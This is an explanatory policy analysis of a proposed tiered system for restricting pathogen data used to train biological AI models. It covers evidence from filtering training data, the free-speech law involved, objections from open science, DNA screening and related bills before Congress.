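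These procedures respond to problems at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose committees decide who can use certain human genetic data. Their decisions can take months and are difficult or impossible to appeal, and scientists have complained that some seem arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues promise faster answers but do not set a deadline for committees. They also want the Board to be independent of the NIH because an agency that pays for research may not judge its risks objectively.

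The rules would cover privately funded scientists too. If Congress acts too slowly, the NIH could impose a first version on the researchers it funds, as it did with early rules on human experiments and genetic engineering. An NIH policy would leave out private laboratories, so the paper treats it only as a fallback. It could also conflict with Directive 189, the presidential policy on fundamental research, which the president might have to change first.

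The Board's hardest job would be to write clear definitions. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier research policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", a phrase that committees can interpret differently. Yet they define each of their own restricted levels as data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system certain things. They acknowledge that experts still have to replace these broad descriptions with objective rules, and until that happens, the proposal has much the same weakness as the earlier policies.

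### Comparison with Restricted Data

| Element | Atomic Energy Act | Biosecurity Data Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Definition by subject | "All data" on weapons, nuclear material and energy | Listed kinds of new data on certain viruses |
| Secret from creation | Yes | Restricted from creation, but open to approved researchers |
| Private information | Covered, though lawyers dispute this | Expressly covered |
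| Crime to disclose | Yes, with intent or reason to believe | No penalty specified |
| Injunction | Yes | None specified |

The proposed system most resembles nuclear Restricted Data in its timing. Because a scientist would classify data before collecting them, the restrictions would apply as soon as the data existed. This would solve a problem that arose with the bird flu papers, whose danger officials recognised only after scientists had written them.

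The proposal avoids two of the Act's main defects by explicitly including private work and by not restricting a whole field of science. It also calls for lifting the restrictions on a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak. But a law that binds private laboratories needs a way to punish violations, and Congress would have to choose among fines, prison and court orders.

### Evidence that leaving out data weakens models

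Some developers have already left viral data out of training. The team behind ESM3, a model that designs proteins, excluded viral proteins from the training data of a public version. Bloomfield and colleagues report that this noticeably reduced its performance on tests involving viruses. The developers of Evo 2, which learns from whole genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how mutations would affect viruses that infect humans.

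These results are suggestive, but the Evo 2 result is hard to interpret because nobody knows how well the model would have done if trained on the missing genomes. Protein models tend to do worse on viral proteins anyway, a pattern that *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models* found when comparing 41 viral and 33 cellular datasets.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, made a fairer comparison by training models of the same design and size with and without viral proteins. They then tested how well the models ranked mutations by their effects, where a score of 1 means perfect agreement with laboratory measurements and 0 means none. In the largest models, which had 3 billion weights, leaving out viral proteins lowered the average score on 31 viral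 tests by 0.124. The drop was 0.068 in models with 650 million weights and was not statistically significant in smaller ones. Performance on non-viral proteins barely changed.

Most of the lost capability involved retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and almost none involved the influenza family. The study covered only one kind of model, with a single training run for each version, and measured skill at prediction rather than the ability to cause harm. Later training can restore some of the lost capability.

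*ViroBench* (2026) found that the diversity of a model's training data mattered more than its size for tasks on viral genomes, which supports controlling data. But *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* found that a model built on ESM3 improved on viral proteins even though ESM3's training had excluded viral sequences. Leaving out a dataset therefore does not firmly limit what later models can do.

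Most of this evidence concerns genetic and protein sequences, many of which are already public and so outside the proposal. Much less of it concerns the new functional data in the higher levels. Bloomfield and colleagues call their categories "hypotheses for further empirical validation" and concede that some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If that approach works widely, they would have to revise the levels.

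There is still a good case for a common standard, because developers now make these decisions separately. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a viral model whose creators judged it low-risk, partly because only 0.2 percent of the viruses in its training data infect humans. They may well be right, but they were assessing the danger of their own model.

### When a private laboratory wants to publish

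Controlling access raises few free-speech problems when the government holds the data. In 1999 the Supreme Court rejected a broad challenge to a California law that limited who could get arrested people's addresses from the police, treating the law as a decision about access to the government's own information. A federal database open only to approved virologists would be similar. The government could probably require grant recipients to deposit data there, at least for work the grant pays for.

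Suppose instead that a company uses its own money to measure how changes in a human virus affect its spread, and wants to post the full results online. A rule that keeps the data in a secure environment would ban the company from publishing its own findings. In Sorrell, the case about prescription records, the Supreme Court distinguished Vermont's law from the California law because Vermont had restricted information already in private hands. The company could draw the same distinction. It would also argue that the rule applies because of the data's subject and stops publication in advance.

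The government would have a better defence for this restriction than for a ban on a scientific paper, because the company might still be able to publish its general conclusions and approved scientists could check the underlying measurements. A huge table of measurements is also useful mainly to a computer, so the government could compare it to the DVD program in Corley. These arguments might persuade a court to accept a narrow rule for very large datasets, but they would be weaker for a short paper like Ron Fouchier's, which people could read and discuss.

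The secure environment could also reintroduce review of papers before publication, which the design seems to avoid. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that reviewers could stop dangerous sequences or detailed laboratory instructions from leaving the environment. If a scientist needs those details for a paper, the reviewer effectively decides what the journal may print.

Deadlines and appeals would help such a system survive a constitutional challenge, but they may not be enough. The Freedman safeguards require the government to go to court and justify the restriction, whereas this proposal leaves it to the scientist to appeal. Congress could fix that by requiring the Board to seek a court order whenever a private laboratory objects. The Board would then need evidence that the particular data would materially increase the danger, and existing experiments provide little.

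*Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (Pannu, 2025) compares the proposal to privacy rules, which many scientists already accept. The comparison shows that researchers can work with restricted data. It is less helpful in court, because medical privacy rules mostly bind people who received someone else's records in confidence, while the company in this example created its own data.

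### Objections from open science

Supporters of open science worry that restrictions will slow the response to an epidemic. During COVID-19, a researcher in China published the virus's sequence without asking the government's permission. Vaccine designers also relied on years of earlier research on a related virus showing that the spike protein was important. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that the restrictions should end for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, and that approved researchers would have access before then. This is a reasonable answer for established laboratories, but it works less well at the start of an outbreak, when officials may not yet know to lift the restrictions and an unapproved scientist may have the most useful idea.

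Another objection is that restrictions could hurt scientists' careers. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, notes that promotion committees reward open publications and software but would probably give little credit for a tool with restricted access. This comment was about AI tools, but scientists who share datasets could face the same problem. The proposal offers public money for secure computing, which would help small laboratories with the cost but would not change how universities judge their staff.

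Supporters stress that few scientists would notice the rules. The host of The Cognitive Revolution put the share of affected data at about 1 percent, but the paper gives no such figure. BDL-1 alone could cover new sequences from a very wide range of viruses, so the burden would depend on how the Board defined BDL-1.

Support for data controls in general is broader than support for these five levels. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the researchers, who met for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, endorsed data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI, which is not the same as approving the five levels.

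The plan also depends on other countries, because Americans can use any dataset that a foreign laboratory posts online. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system cannot work in the long run unless every country with major biological research adopts similar rules. Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss why the United States could still lead, since it generates most of the data in the higher levels. Pannu also argues that no government benefits from a pandemic it cannot control. However, restricted data may lose the export exemptions for published and fundamental research, as the bird flu papers did, so Congress would need to make sure that approved foreign scientists could use the data without waiting for a separate licence.

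### Controlling DNA instead

Some people would rather control the physical materials, because someone still has to make whatever an AI system designs, as the Congressional Research Service notes. Screening DNA orders restricts that step without limiting what scientists may publish. Fortune (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft pressed Congress in June 2026 for stronger safeguards on DNA synthesis.

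Pannu supports both approaches and asked Congress for a law on DNA synthesis in the same testimony. She does not rely on screening alone because AI tools may help people design sequences that the screening software does not recognise. Limiting the data could make such tools less capable, and screening could catch some of the sequences they produce.

This is persuasive as policy, but the order in which Congress acts could matter in court. Under strict scrutiny, a judge would ask whether the government had tried something less restrictive than controlling private scientists' data. The November 2026 synthesis policy covers only recipients of federal money, so a private laboratory could argue that Congress should first require screening for everyone. The government would have a stronger case for data controls if universal screening were already required and experiments showed that it missed important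 threats.

### What Congress is considering

In December 2025, Pannu asked Congress to have the White House science office develop a formal system of biological data controls. The bills introduced since then focus more on making data useful and protecting that data from China.

The main proposal is the Web of Biological Data Act, which a bipartisan group introduced on June 11, 2026, according to *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026) from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a body Congress set up. The bill would have the energy secretary create a single point of entry to high-quality biological data, especially data that the government manages or funds (Ripon Advance, *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act*, 2026). Pannu had earlier urged Congress to advance legislation for such a system because it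 would include tiers of access to prevent misuse. The system could therefore be used to test restrictions on federal data, under the Department of Energy, which already controls Restricted Data.

Another bill, described in NSCEB's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026), would set federal standards to make biological data easier to use in AI models, with minimum requirements for some federally funded research. The standards need not conflict with access controls, because consistent labels could also help officials identify sensitive data. But if laboratories prepare more data for AI before anyone agrees on what to restrict, they may publish some data that the Board would later want to protect.

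*House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA* (Starks, 2026) describes a third bill, from September 2026, that would direct the government's cybersecurity agency to strengthen protections for biotechnology companies and sensitive genomic data. The bill deals with data theft, not voluntary release by the owner. As their supporters describe them, none of the three bills would create a Pathogen Data Board or stop a private laboratory from publishing its own data.
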